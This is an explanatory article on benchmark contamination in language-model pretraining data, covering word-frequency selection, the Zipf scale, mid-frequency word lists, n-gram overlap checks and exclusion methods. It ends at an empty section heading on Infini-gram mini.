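# Choosing evaluation words by frequency to reduce overlap with pretraining data

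## Benchmark contamination and word frequency

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare language models. A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web, where benchmarks also appear. Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close equivalents get into that corpus. A model can then score well by recalling text from the corpus, without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

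One way test designers have tried to limit contamination is to select question words by frequency and exclude the common ones, reasoning that rare words appear less often in training data. How well this works depends on what kind of overlap with the training data distorts a model's score, and overlap in individual words is only one possibility.

### How a test gets into the training text

Test sets usually get into pretraining data because researchers publish them so that others can rerun the test, and the test sets are then copied and crawled. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked for benchmarks in C4, a corpus of filtered web pages from April 2019, and described two ways for a dataset to end up in such a corpus. Its creators either built it from text that was already online, such as news articles, or uploaded it after making it, for example to GitHub.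 If the text was online first, a crawl can include it before the benchmark exists, so keeping the finished benchmark secret doesn't prevent the overlap.

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that new benchmarks spread quickly through repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. A developer who leaves out the original may therefore still collect copies. Medical exam questions spread especially easily because exam-preparation sites redistribute them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that search the web while they answer, older medical exam tests showed stronger signs of contamination. Much of the copying is innocent. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the places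 where benchmark questions reappear. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced matches to their source pages and found quizzes that had borrowed benchmark questions, and blogs and papers that quoted a single question as an example.

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly crawls the web and makes the results available for free. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that its August crawl ran for two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them from addresses it had not crawled before. Developers filter these crawls, merge them and add other material. According to Dodge and colleagues, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 60% of its training data from 41 monthly Common Crawl snapshots. Four models in the recent open K2-Horizon family trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, part web text and part synthetic (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). That is too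 much text for anyone to read through to check whether it contains a test.

Contamination by this route is common enough that *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports of its presence or absence, covering 91 evaluation datasets. The corpora in those reports were mainly Common Crawl snapshots, GitHub code or mixtures of sources.

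A finding of little contamination can also go out of date. Xu and colleagues searched several corpora for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They counted a problem as present if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in the corpus. They found 0.2% of their sample in a corpus that ends in 2022 and 5.5% in the Common Crawl snapshot of January 2025. The next snapshot had 0.8%, so the figure depends heavily on which pages the crawler fetched.

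### Why the score becomes ambiguous

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare contamination to an exam in which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. An examiner who sees only the marks cannot tell which student is which. Evaluating a language model is usually harder still, because outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

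A model's output can sometimes reveal that it was trained on a benchmark. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order, with the options and correct answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". Counting only items whose complete question, options and answer all matched, the model wrote out 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval.

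The model's average over 20 benchmarks was 85.17, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest. Neither average measures the model's ability, because the first includes answers it recalled and the second excludes correct answers that it might well have reached unaided. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points when rescored this way, so the uncertainty varies by model, and a published score alone does not show how large it is.

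### The word, the question and the answer

Suppose a vocabulary test includes a question on which word is closest in meaning to *garrulous*, with the options *talkative*, *hungry*, *careful* and *pale*. "The model has seen this before" could mean three different things.

Overlap with pretraining data could mean that the model has seen the word, for example in a novel that describes a garrulous taxi driver. A vocabulary test measures what a reader has learned about words from reading, so this exposure is not a defect in the test. A model that had never seen *garrulous* could only guess. Even a dictionary entry that defines *garrulous* as "talkative" is a legitimate way to learn it. A page that rewords the test question, known as a semantic duplicate, is a harder case. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets the system reach the score without using the ability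 the test is claimed to measure.

Pretraining data may also contain a test question without its answer. For example, a quiz page may print the question with all four options, while the answer key is on another page or not published. Training on the quiz page may make the question's wording more predictable to the model, but the page doesn't show which option is correct.

The training data may instead include the question with its answer, "talkative", printed underneath. A model that has memorized this page can get the item right even if it hasn't learned what *garrulous* means.

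Dodge and colleagues called the last two cases input contamination and input-and-label contamination, where the label is the correct answer. They held that a test set is unfit for evaluation if its labels are in the corpus, and that inputs alone could still make results misleading when a model gets few or no training examples for the task. Their counts also show that a match between test text and corpus text can mean little. One test asks whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a given question. They found 53.6% of its sentences in the C4 corpus but only 1.8% of its questions, as one would expect if the corpus had simply included the Wikipedia text.

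*DCR* (2025) formalizes the same distinction. Exposure to the question means that some training text $d$ and some test question $b$ satisfy $\mathrm{Sim}(d,b) \geq \theta$, where $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures similarity and $\theta$ is a chosen threshold. Exposure to the answer requires the same condition, with its own threshold, and matching labels, $l_d = l_b$. Most of the practical difficulty is in choosing $\mathrm{Sim}$ and $\theta$, which determine how alike two texts must be.

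To find out how often a matched question appears with its answer, Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the matches from the Pile (which ends in 2020), DCLM-baseline (which ends in 2022), and the January 2025 crawl.

| What the corpus held | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in ordinary prose | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
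| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text that matched by chance | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

So most matches reveal the answer, but in the newest of these corpora nearly a third do not. An overlap rate alone does not distinguish between the two kinds of match.

Choosing words by frequency changes how often a model sees the tested words in training. If *garrulous* is replaced with a rarer word, fewer training documents will contain the tested word. But contamination is exposure to the test's questions and answers, which the replacement doesn't directly affect. Once the test is online, the question about the rarer word is copied and crawled along with the rest. An indirect effect is possible but would have to be tested empirically.

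*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can inflect Modern Greek nouns, adjectives and verbs. Each answer is itself a word form, so a model that has read the form often enough may simply recall it. Perros and colleagues therefore prefer rarer words, for which a correct form is better evidence that the model has learned the rule. To address contamination, they also publish the list of dictionary words they used, so that developers can keep those words out of training data. They evidently did not think that choosing rarer words made this unnecessary.

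### Types, tokens and n-grams

A word count can measure tokens, which are occurrences, or types, which are distinct words. For example, "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, because *the* occurs twice. Model developers instead use "token" for the word fragments in a model's input and output. The 22 trillion above are these subword tokens.

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014) compiled *SUBTLEX-UK*, a word frequency list, from three years of subtitles on nine BBC channels. The subtitles contained 201.7 million tokens but only 332,987 types. Dropping every type that occurred in just one broadcast, mostly typing errors and noises such as "aaaarrrrgh", removed 52% of the types but less than 0.2% of the tokens. About 80% of the types in the list occur less than once per million words. Picking types at random from such a list will therefore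 yield mostly rare words, even though most of the words heard in the programmes are common. For the same reason, a frequency percentile means little unless one knows whether it ranks types or tokens.

Single words cannot identify a test question, so searches for copied questions use longer strings. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and a text of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 of them. The *garrulous* question has eight words without its options, so it contains six 3-grams ("Which word is", "word is closest" and so on), one 8-gram and no 13-grams. The GPT-3 developers compared n-grams of 8 to 13 words. Shorter strings produce accidental matches. For example, Xu and colleagues cite the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appeared in a list of unrelated conversational sentences.

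### The Zipf scale

Raw counts depend on the size of the corpus, so psychologists long reported frequencies per million words. An influential list from 1967 used a corpus of one million words, so its lowest possible value was one per million, and many researchers came to treat that as the lowest frequency a word could have. In larger corpora, most word types turned out to be rarer. Taking logarithms did not help much, because words rarer than one per million get negative values, and van Heuven and colleagues observed that users tended to avoid those.

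Their remedy was to count per billion:

$$\text{Zipf value} = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences per billion words})$$

A word that occurs once per million words, or 1,000 times per billion, has a Zipf value of 3. Each additional point means the word is ten times as frequent, so a word that occurs a hundred times per million has a value of 5. Brysbaert (2013) announced the scale in *SUBTLEX-UK*, a notice to a linguists' mailing list, before the article appeared. The scale is named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who studied regularities in word frequency. Values run from about 1 to 7, with only a few words such as *have* at the top, and the line between rare and common words is somewhere between 3 and 4. Perros and colleagues prefer words at 3 or below for their Greek test and avoid those at 4 or above.

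A word missing from the corpus has a count of zero, which has no logarithm. SUBTLEX-UK therefore adds one to every count and slightly increases the corpus size to compensate. A word that occurs once in the subtitles then has a Zipf value of 0.997, and a word that never occurs has a value of about 0.7.

When test authors borrow the scale, a word's Zipf value still describes its frequency in the corpus behind the list, here British television, and the word may be more or less common in a model's pretraining corpus. The value is also a rate, so a rare word can still appear many times in a large corpus. A word with a Zipf value of 3 is rare by this standard, but at the same rate it would occur millions of times in 22 trillion tokens.

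Test authors have three main ways to try to keep their items out of training data: choosing real words of middling or low frequency, searching the corpus and excluding what they find, and inventing words that no corpus should contain. Four questions distinguish these approaches: whether rarer words mean less overlap with the corpus, whether word frequency changes what the test measures, what overlap checks miss, and what can be inferred about a score from an overlap figure.

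## The case for words of middling frequency

The main advantage of choosing words by frequency is that test authors can do it without seeing the training data, because common words are much the same in every large collection of English. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, compared FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with the less carefully filtered OpenWebText. The 2,500 most common words made up 74.4% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% in OpenWebText, and the two lists shared about three quarters of their words. The FineWeb-Edu list also covered 72% to 78% of the tokens in four benchmarks. Test authors can therefore be fairly sure that a model has read these words very often, whichever corpus its developer used, and can look for test words among less common ones.

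### Why exclude both ends

Authors exclude the most common words to make recall less likely. Suppose a model must give the past tense of *walk*. *Walked* is so frequent that the model could produce it from memory even if it has not learned to add *-ed*. A model is much less likely to have stored the past tense of *ensorcell*, a verb meaning to bewitch, so *ensorcelled* is better evidence that it has learned the rule. The same reasoning applies to the phrases a word usually appears in. A model that continues *commit a* with *crime* may only be repeating a stock phrase.

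The argument is strongest for tests like the past-tense one, where the answer is a form of the tested word, because ordinary text that contains the word may also contain the answer. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions like the one about *garrulous*.

A test word can be too rare, because a model may not know it, and a wrong answer then shows only a gap in the model's vocabulary. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They trained small models on texts from five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million tokens for each period, and asked them to supply the missing word in example sentences from the Oxford English Dictionary (OED). To make the comparison fair, they dropped sentences containing words that occurred fewer than twice in any of the five training sets, which cut the test from 50,400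 examples to 14,600. A large modern model would need far fewer exclusions, but some words would still be too rare for it.

Small models predict rare words badly. Kim trained a model with 85 million parameters on 30 billion subword tokens and measured its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. With the smallest vocabulary tested, the average loss was 3.8 for the 2,500 most common words and 10.2 for the 20,000 rarest, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 47 and 1 in 27,000. Part of this gap would remain even for a model that had learned every word perfectly, because a rare word is hard to predict in almost any sentence.

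Rare words also cause trouble for human raters, who have to check that each test item is correct and sounds natural. A rater who needs a dictionary to understand a word will struggle to judge the sentence around it.

Tokenizers, which cut text into subword tokens, create another difficulty because they keep common words whole and tend to split rare ones. In Kim's experiments, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 24,000 already gave a single token to more than 95% of the 2,500 most common words. Splitting can change a score for reasons that have little to do with vocabulary knowledge. If a model must get every token right and has a 90% chance on each, it succeeds on 90% of one-token words but only 66% of four-token words.

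Finally, counts are unreliable for rare words. SUBTLEX-UK, the British subtitle list, comes from 201.7 million tokens. A word with a true Zipf value of 3 should occur about 200 times in that corpus, which is enough for a decent estimate. A word with a true value of 1 should occur about twice, and it would have a 13% chance of not appearing at all if its occurrences were independent. In practice, a rare word often occurs several times in one programme and nowhere else, so the uncertainty is larger than this. Frequency lists also contain errors, which matter most when the counts are small.

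### From a frequency source to a word list

Applying both limits produces a mid-frequency lexicon, a list of words whose frequency falls between the two. Building one takes several decisions, and each one changes which words are on the list.

An evaluation author first needs a source of word counts. Subtitles are a reasonable guide to the words people know, while web text is closer to what models are trained on. In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) used a trillion-word Google web corpus because they judged its frequency distribution to be close to that of the web crawls in pretraining data. Some sources also report dispersion, a measure of how evenly a word is spread through the corpus. UCREL, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, gives it on a scale from 0 to 1 in its *Frequency lists*, which are based on the British National Corpus. A low value means that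 a few texts may account for most of a word's occurrences.

The author then has to decide what counts as one word. *Garner*, *garners*, *garnered* and *garnering* are four forms of one dictionary word. If each occurred once per million words, each would have a Zipf value of 3, but the dictionary word would have a value of 3.6. The count for *garnered* alone is the relevant one if the worry is that a model will recall that form, while the total is more informative about whether the model or a human rater knows the verb at all.

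The limits can be Zipf values, ranks or percentiles. Zipf values are the easiest to compare between studies, because ranks and percentiles also depend on which other words are on the list.

A band taken straight from a frequency list will contain a lot of junk. Awad and colleagues kept only words that also appeared in a set of dictionary word lists, which removed web addresses, scanning errors and technical debris. In *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), a study of why new words arise, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues used part-of-speech tagging to remove proper nouns from their Twitter candidates. About half of the remaining 938 were still unsuitable, so they removed leftover names, foreign words, typing errors and words that were not really new by hand, which left 459.

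Ambiguous words need separate attention because a frequency count usually combines all of a word's senses. One of the OED sentences that Fittschen and colleagues used ends in *pound*, meaning a place where the police keep impounded cars, a sense the dictionary dates to 1970. *Pound* is a common word, but mostly in its senses of money and weight. An author who wants a frequency that reflects the intended sense has to count the senses separately or choose a word with only one main sense.

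Even within a frequency band, a random draw favours the rarer words. Fittschen and colleagues restricted their OED test to words that occur between once and 1,000 times per million, and about 77% of the dictionary entries in that range occur fewer than ten times per million. To represent the whole band, an author can divide it into slices of equal width on the Zipf scale and draw the same number of words from each.

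Many tests also need comparison words, which should differ from the test words only in the property under study. Ryskina and colleagues paired each new word with an established one of similar meaning whose length differed by at most three letters. In print, for example, they paired *sunblock* with *nicotine* and *e-mail* with *message*. The frequency condition was

$$\left|\frac{z(w_n)}{V_n} - \frac{z(w_c)}{V_c}\right| \leq 0.01$$

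where $z$ is a word's frequency rank, $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, and the subscripts refer to the new word and its comparison word, which came from corpora of different periods. They found partners for 557 of 746 new words in print but only 231 of 459 on Twitter, so strict matching can cost a study half its items.

The condition is also much stricter for rare words than for common ones. Their vocabularies had about 100,000 words, so the tolerance was about 1,000 ranks. That is a small difference in frequency near rank 50,000, but at the top of the list it would allow the most common word in English to match the thousandth most common, which is hundreds of times rarer. Matching on Zipf values avoids this.

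The last step is to publish the word list with each word's frequency value, the corpus it came from and the unit counted. Without these details, nobody can tell whether two studies that both used "mid-frequency words" used comparable words.

### What "the 40th to 60th percentile" means

A percentile range is an ambiguous way to define middling frequency. Words from the 40th to 60th frequency percentile could be some of the most common words in English or words that hardly anyone knows.

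Suppose a list ranks $V$ types from the commonest down, and the word at rank $i$ occurs $c_i$ times. A word at rank $r$ then has two possible percentiles:

$$P_{\text{type}}(r) = 100 \cdot \frac{r}{V} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{token}}(r) = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{V} c_i}$$

A word's type percentile is how far down the frequency list it falls, and its token percentile is the share of running text made up of that word and all more common ones.

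When percentiles are counted over tokens, the 40th to 60th percentile is near the top of the frequency list. Kim found that the most common 2,500 words cover 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu, so the 60th percentile must come before rank 2,500. If a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is approximately true of English, the 40th percentile is at roughly rank 50 and the 60th at roughly rank 500. The upper limit is supposed to exclude words in this range, such as *people* and *school*.

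Counting each word in a large dictionary once gives a very different result. The OED sorts its entries into eight frequency bands, and Fittschen and colleagues reproduce the share of non-obsolete entries in each. The Zipf values and running totals below follow from their figures.

| OED band | Occurrences per million words | Zipf value | Share of entries | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | more than 1,000 | above 6 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
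| 7 | 100–1,000 | 5–6 | 0.18% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 10–100 | 4–5 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 1–10 | 3–4 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 0.1–1 | 2–3 | 11% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1 | 1–2 | 20% | 36.2% |
| 2 | less than 0.01 | below 1 | 45% | 81.2% |
| 1 | not given | not given | 18% | 99.2% |

Bands 8 to 3 together hold 36.2% of the dictionary's entries, band 2 brings the total to 81.2%, and band 1 holds 18%. The 40th, 50th and 60th percentiles are therefore all in band 2, whether counted from the common or the rare end, so the median entry occurs less than once per hundred million words.

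Most readers would not recognise such words. In *Embolden* (2018), the language columnist Dot Wordsworth gives *amortizable*, *prelapsarian* and *contumacious* as examples from band 3, the next more frequent band. The blog Quantum Theology (2018) gives *epithymetic* as an example from band 2 and quotes the dictionary's description of the band as "almost exclusively terms which are not part of normal discourse". A word at the 60th percentile over tokens is more than ten thousand times as frequent as these.

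Even a type percentile means little unless the author says how long the list is. Ryskina and colleagues analysed modern published writing containing 2.5 million types, but kept only the most frequent 99,000 or so. The word at rank 50,000 is almost exactly in the middle of the shortened list but in the top 2% of the full one.

### A Greek test that prefers rarer words

MORFES, the test of Modern Greek inflection, applies the argument about recall. Perros and colleagues built it from 500 items, one for each of 300 verbs, 100 nouns and 100 adjectives. Some items require a single form, such as the genitive singular of a noun, and others require a whole set, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense. The model answers each item twice, once by choosing among four candidates and once by writing the answer. The requested form is never the one in the prompt, so the model cannot succeed by copying.

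Perros and colleagues took their word frequencies from a corpus of Greek subtitles. They preferred words with a Zipf value of 3 or below, avoided those at 4 or above, and accepted those in between. They set no lower limit on frequency. They used real words because they wanted to test real Greek, although invented words would have ruled out stored forms altogether.

A Greek dictionary lists a verb under its first-person singular present, the equivalent of "I write". This is not among a verb's most frequent forms, and for many common verbs it is rare in the subtitles. Counting only that form would have made common verbs look rare, so each verb's count combines its basic forms in the present, the imperfect and the aorist (the simple past), with separate counts for the active and passive voices. For nouns and adjectives, only the dictionary form, the nominative singular, was counted. Values for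 the two groups are therefore not quite comparable, because the value for a noun or adjective leaves out its other forms.

| | Low (3 or below) | Transitional (3–4) | High (4 or above) | No value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns and adjectives | 86 | 107 | 0 | 7 |
| Verbs | 138 | 147 | 8 | 7 |

Only 224 of the 500 words, or 45%, are in the preferred band, while 254 are transitional. Another 14 have no value because none of the forms counted occurs in the subtitles. The test therefore mostly avoids common words, but more than half of its words are not ones the authors would classify as rare.

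The eight high-frequency verbs are mainly irregular ones, such as those for "be" and "have". A language's most irregular verbs tend to be among its most frequent, so a test that covers the whole inflectional system has to include them. They fit the test's purpose poorly because even a fluent speaker has to learn each unpredictable form individually, so items about them probably measure stored knowledge. There are only eight of these verbs, so they have little effect on the total score.

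Another problem is that frequency is measured for the dictionary word, while the worry is that a model will recall the particular form the item asks for. A Greek verb has around a hundred forms, some much rarer than others. A model can therefore be much more likely to have seen the answer for one verb than for another with the same frequency value.

The models did much better at choosing forms than at writing them. Meltemi, an open model built for Greek, chose correctly on 76.8% of items but wrote fully correct answers on only 13.6%. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger general model, scored 81.8% on choosing and 63.0% on writing. Perros and colleagues suggest that the Greek models may rely more on memorised forms than on rules, but these models are also much smaller, which could explain the gap by itself. Perros and colleagues don't report scores for each frequency band, which would help to decide between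 the two explanations, because a model that relies on recall should do worse on the low band than on the transitional one.

They also did not search any corpus for the words, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the words and their forms are absent from a model's pretraining data. For their own model, Sophea-Genesis-1, they kept all 500 words out of the later training data that teaches inflection. This is a stronger precaution than preferring rare words, but it does not cover the pretraining of the Qwen model they started from.

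### Where other authors put the middle

Awad and colleagues set their limits at ranks 10,000 and 40,000. They were studying why language models write with a limited vocabulary. A model gives a probability to every possible next subword token, and most systems discard the unlikely ones before choosing. The Word Coverage Score is the proportion of cases in which a word that a human author used would survive this filter. If the filter keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, a word $w$ made of pieces $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ survives in context $c$ when

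$$\mathcal{R}_k(w,c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{rank}(t_i) \leq k\big) = 1$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If any piece fails, the product is zero and the whole word fails.

They excluded words more common than the 10,000th-ranked because such words should survive the filter anyway. They also excluded words beyond rank 40,000, where they expected noise and words for which models may have had too little training data. They drew 100 words at random from the remaining band and found ten passages for each in books published before 1919. The average score across models and settings was 0.290 for base models and 0.277 for the versions further trained to follow instructions.

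These limits suit their question, but they were not meant to prevent contamination and would probably do little against it. The passages come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a model may well have been trained on the exact sentence containing the target word, however rare the word is.

Converting the ranks to Zipf values shows how far authors disagree. By the inverse-rank rule used above, rank 10,000 is just below 4 and rank 40,000 is a little above 3. Real frequencies fall faster than the rule predicts at such ranks, so the lower limit may be under 3. The band therefore largely coincides with the band Perros and colleagues call transitional. Fittschen and colleagues chose words between 3 and 6 for their OED test, to avoid exceptionally rare ones. Their range starts where the preferred range for MORFES ends, and it includes everything from 4 to 6, which Perros and colleagues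 try to avoid. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since the tests have different purposes and Fittschen and colleagues used very small training sets. Still, "middling frequency" has no agreed meaning, so a reader has to look up the limits each time.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) made the most extreme use of rarity in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They gave models written descriptions of fictional languages and asked them to write or translate in those languages. They built much of the vocabulary from letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and QT. They reasoned that these pairs would be scarce in training data, so a model could not produce the right output by following familiar patterns.

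One experiment requested an ordinary English story, an English story with the letter pairs listed in the prompt, and a story in a language made from those pairs. The median share of rare pairs in the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0%, 0.2% and 56.6% respectively. Listing the pairs had little effect by itself, so the model was evidently following the instruction to write in the new language. However, the strange spelling led to more splitting. Across 13 tokenizers, a sample answer in the new language needed on average 2.6 times as many subword tokens per character as an ordinary English story. A lower limit on word frequency is meant to prevent this kind of splitting.

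Neither Perros and colleagues nor Awad and colleagues report checking whether their models had been exposed to the test material. Fittschen and colleagues did count words in their own training sets, but to make sure that their models had seen each word often enough. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight corpora, including the Pile, C4 and DCLM-baseline, for phrases from their prompts and answers. They found one paraphrase of a rule, which appeared at most four times in any corpus, in unrelated text about embroidery files and email links. They also checked whether word sequences in the corpora would predict the correct translations, and found that they almost never did.

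This is good evidence that those corpora did not contain the test questions or answers, though GPT-4o's own training data was not available to search. It is weaker evidence that using rare letter pairs helped. The tasks were newly written, so the full prompts and answers would probably have been absent from older corpora even if they had used ordinary English vocabulary. Testing whether rarity lowered exposure would have required running the same search on a version of the test with common letter pairs. Rarity also did not protect the tasks once they were in use. During pilot testing, ChatGPT appeared to recall fragments of one rule weeks after the researchers had tried it.

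## The case for searching the corpus and excluding what is found

Test authors can measure overlap by searching the corpus instead of guessing at it from word frequency. If a page in the corpus contains a test question, a search for the question's wording will find it, however rare or common the words are.

A benchmark's overlap with a corpus can be hard to predict from its vocabulary. Xu and colleagues searched the DCLM-baseline corpus for 1,000 questions each from MMLU and WinoGrande, and found more than a quarter of the MMLU questions and none from WinoGrande. Anyone going by word frequency would have expected more overlap for WinoGrande, a set of short puzzles about everyday situations in plain English, than for MMLU, which consists of exam questions on 57 subjects, many of them full of technical terms. MMLU probably overlapped more because many of its questions came from practice exams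 that were already online, whereas people wrote the WinoGrande puzzles for the test.

Authors have to search for whole questions or sentences, because nearly every dictionary word occurs somewhere in a web crawl, and excluding every word found would leave few real words. Even a word with a Zipf value of 1 would occur tens of thousands of times in DCLM-baseline, which has 3.8 trillion subword tokens.

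### Three things called an exclusion list

Researchers use "exclusion list" for several different things, and it matters who does the excluding.

A test author can write more questions than the test needs, search an index of a web crawl for each one, and drop those that turn up. The same method can be applied to a finished test. In *MixtureVitae*, which describes a training corpus built mainly from openly licensed text, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) removed every test problem that shared at least one 13-gram with their corpus. This reduced GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, from 1,319 problems to 1,235, and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, from 500 to 331. Dropping items requires nobody else's cooperation, but the remaining items are no longer a random sample of the original test. In MBPP, exercises whose wording or code resembles other people's are the most likely to be removed.

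A model developer can instead exclude training documents that match a test. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, searched about 62 million web documents for nine benchmarks and removed the 243 that matched. This leaves the test intact but protects only models trained on the filtered corpus. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, recommend leaving out contaminated tests when a model has already been trained, and cleaning the corpus when building a new one.

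The term can also mean a list of web addresses or marker strings that developers are asked to avoid. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages not to fetch. Each crawler has its own name, such as Common Crawl's CCBot or OpenAI's GPTBot, so Common Crawl says sites set permissions separately for each one. The method can work well when a crawler complies. Search Engine Journal found only three records from bbc.com among the 2.14 billion pages of the July 2026 crawl, because CCBot had complied with the BBC's block.

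A test author can put the same long random string, often called a canary string, in every file of a test so that developers can find and drop any document that contains it. The word list that Perros and colleagues published with their Greek test is a similar request to developers. These methods, like robots.txt files, depend on developers honouring them, and they do little to exclude copies. A robots.txt file covers only the site it is on, and someone who quotes a test question in a blog post is unlikely to include the canary string.

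### How the standard check works

Dropping test items or training documents depends on finding text that the test and the corpus share. The usual method goes back to GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, describes a search for any run of 13 words that the training data shared with a benchmark. The developers cut out each matching run and a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces. A bug left some of the overlaps in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so the developers also marked the test items that overlapped and compared scores with and without them. Several language-modelling benchmarks overlapped almost completely with the training data, and the developers left these out of the paper.

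Other developers have used variations of this method. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) notes that the GPT-4 developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters instead of 13 words. Such checks are popular because they are simple and fast, but they can miss text that has been slightly reworded.

For MixtureVitae, for example, Nguyen and colleagues first normalise the text so that trivial differences do not hide a match. They convert variant encodings of the same character to one form, put everything in lower case, split the text into words, and delete very common words such as *the* and *of*.

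Next they cut each benchmark into 13-grams. They discard boilerplate such as exam instructions, and any 13-gram that also occurs in the training questions published with the benchmark. They store the rest as hashes, short codes computed from the text that are quicker to compare than the text itself.

They then put every training document through the same steps and look up its 13-grams in the stored set. A document counts as contaminated if it passes two thresholds. It must contain at least three different 13-grams from the benchmark, and these must make up at least 0.1% of the document's own:

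$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct matching 13-grams}}{\text{distinct 13-grams in the document}} \geq 0.001$$

Three matches are enough to exclude a document with up to 3,000 distinct 13-grams, while a book with 100,000 would need 100. The coverage rule prevents a whole book from being thrown out because a test quotes one passage from it, but it also means a single leaked question can go unnoticed in a very long document.

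Nguyen and colleagues ran this check on all 345.7 million documents in their corpus and flagged 0.142% of them. Most matches were with two programming tests, HumanEval (341,554 documents) and MBPP (303,558). HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, matched 186. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it matched about 2,000 documents per problem, which would be a surprising number of copies of the test itself. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the overlap to their large collection of public code, which contains solutions to common exercises.

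The threshold for overlap can determine how many test items a search flags. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, counts a test item as "dirty" if any of its n-grams occurs in the training data. By that rule, 3,013 of the 3,270 questions in BoolQ were dirty, compared with 6 of the 1,767 puzzles in WinoGrande. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about passages from Wikipedia, so many of its matches may be with Wikipedia itself.

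A further problem with tests of single words is that their questions are often short. The *garrulous* question has only twelve words, including its four options, and eight without common words. A 13-word check would find no overlap even if a thousand websites had copied the question and its answer. Checking vocabulary tests therefore requires shorter strings, which produce more accidental matches.

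### Why the check ignores common strings

Even fairly long strings can be too common to indicate a leak. Elazar and colleagues counted the most frequent 10-grams in ten corpora and found that many were punctuation or website boilerplate. A row of ten dashes occurs 3.64 billion times in the Pile, and the blog notice "You can follow any responses to this entry through the" occurs about 752,000 times in C4. If a test question contained such a string, it would match a huge number of pages unrelated to the test.

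The GPT-3 developers dealt with this by ignoring any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents. They inspected these 13-grams and found that most were well-known phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that a model might as well learn.

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, applied a similar rule to about 155 million English web documents, which they had machine-translated into 36 languages to make a multilingual corpus. They cut 32 benchmarks into n-grams of 8 to 13 words and counted a match as a leak only if the n-gram occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. This flagged 34,969 documents, or about 0.02%. Two thirds of them matched BoolQ, and none matched GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Idahl and colleagues considered the risk low enough to release their corpus without removing the flagged documents.

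Frequency is therefore also useful in the overlap check, where a match is more informative if the whole matching string is rare. Authors who choose rare words or a mid-frequency lexicon hope instead to make matches less likely. If a test and a web page share an eight-word string that occurs almost nowhere else, one was probably copied from the other, or both were copied from the same source. A rare word in a question should therefore make leaked copies easier to recognise, but this benefit is separate from keeping the question out of the corpus.

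The exemption could cause the check to miss the most widely leaked test questions. A question copied to twenty quiz sites occurs more than ten times, so a rule of this kind would treat it as boilerplate and not flag it. Removing duplicate pages before the check reduces the problem, but copies of a question on otherwise different pages would remain.

### Searching whole crawls with Infini-gram mini

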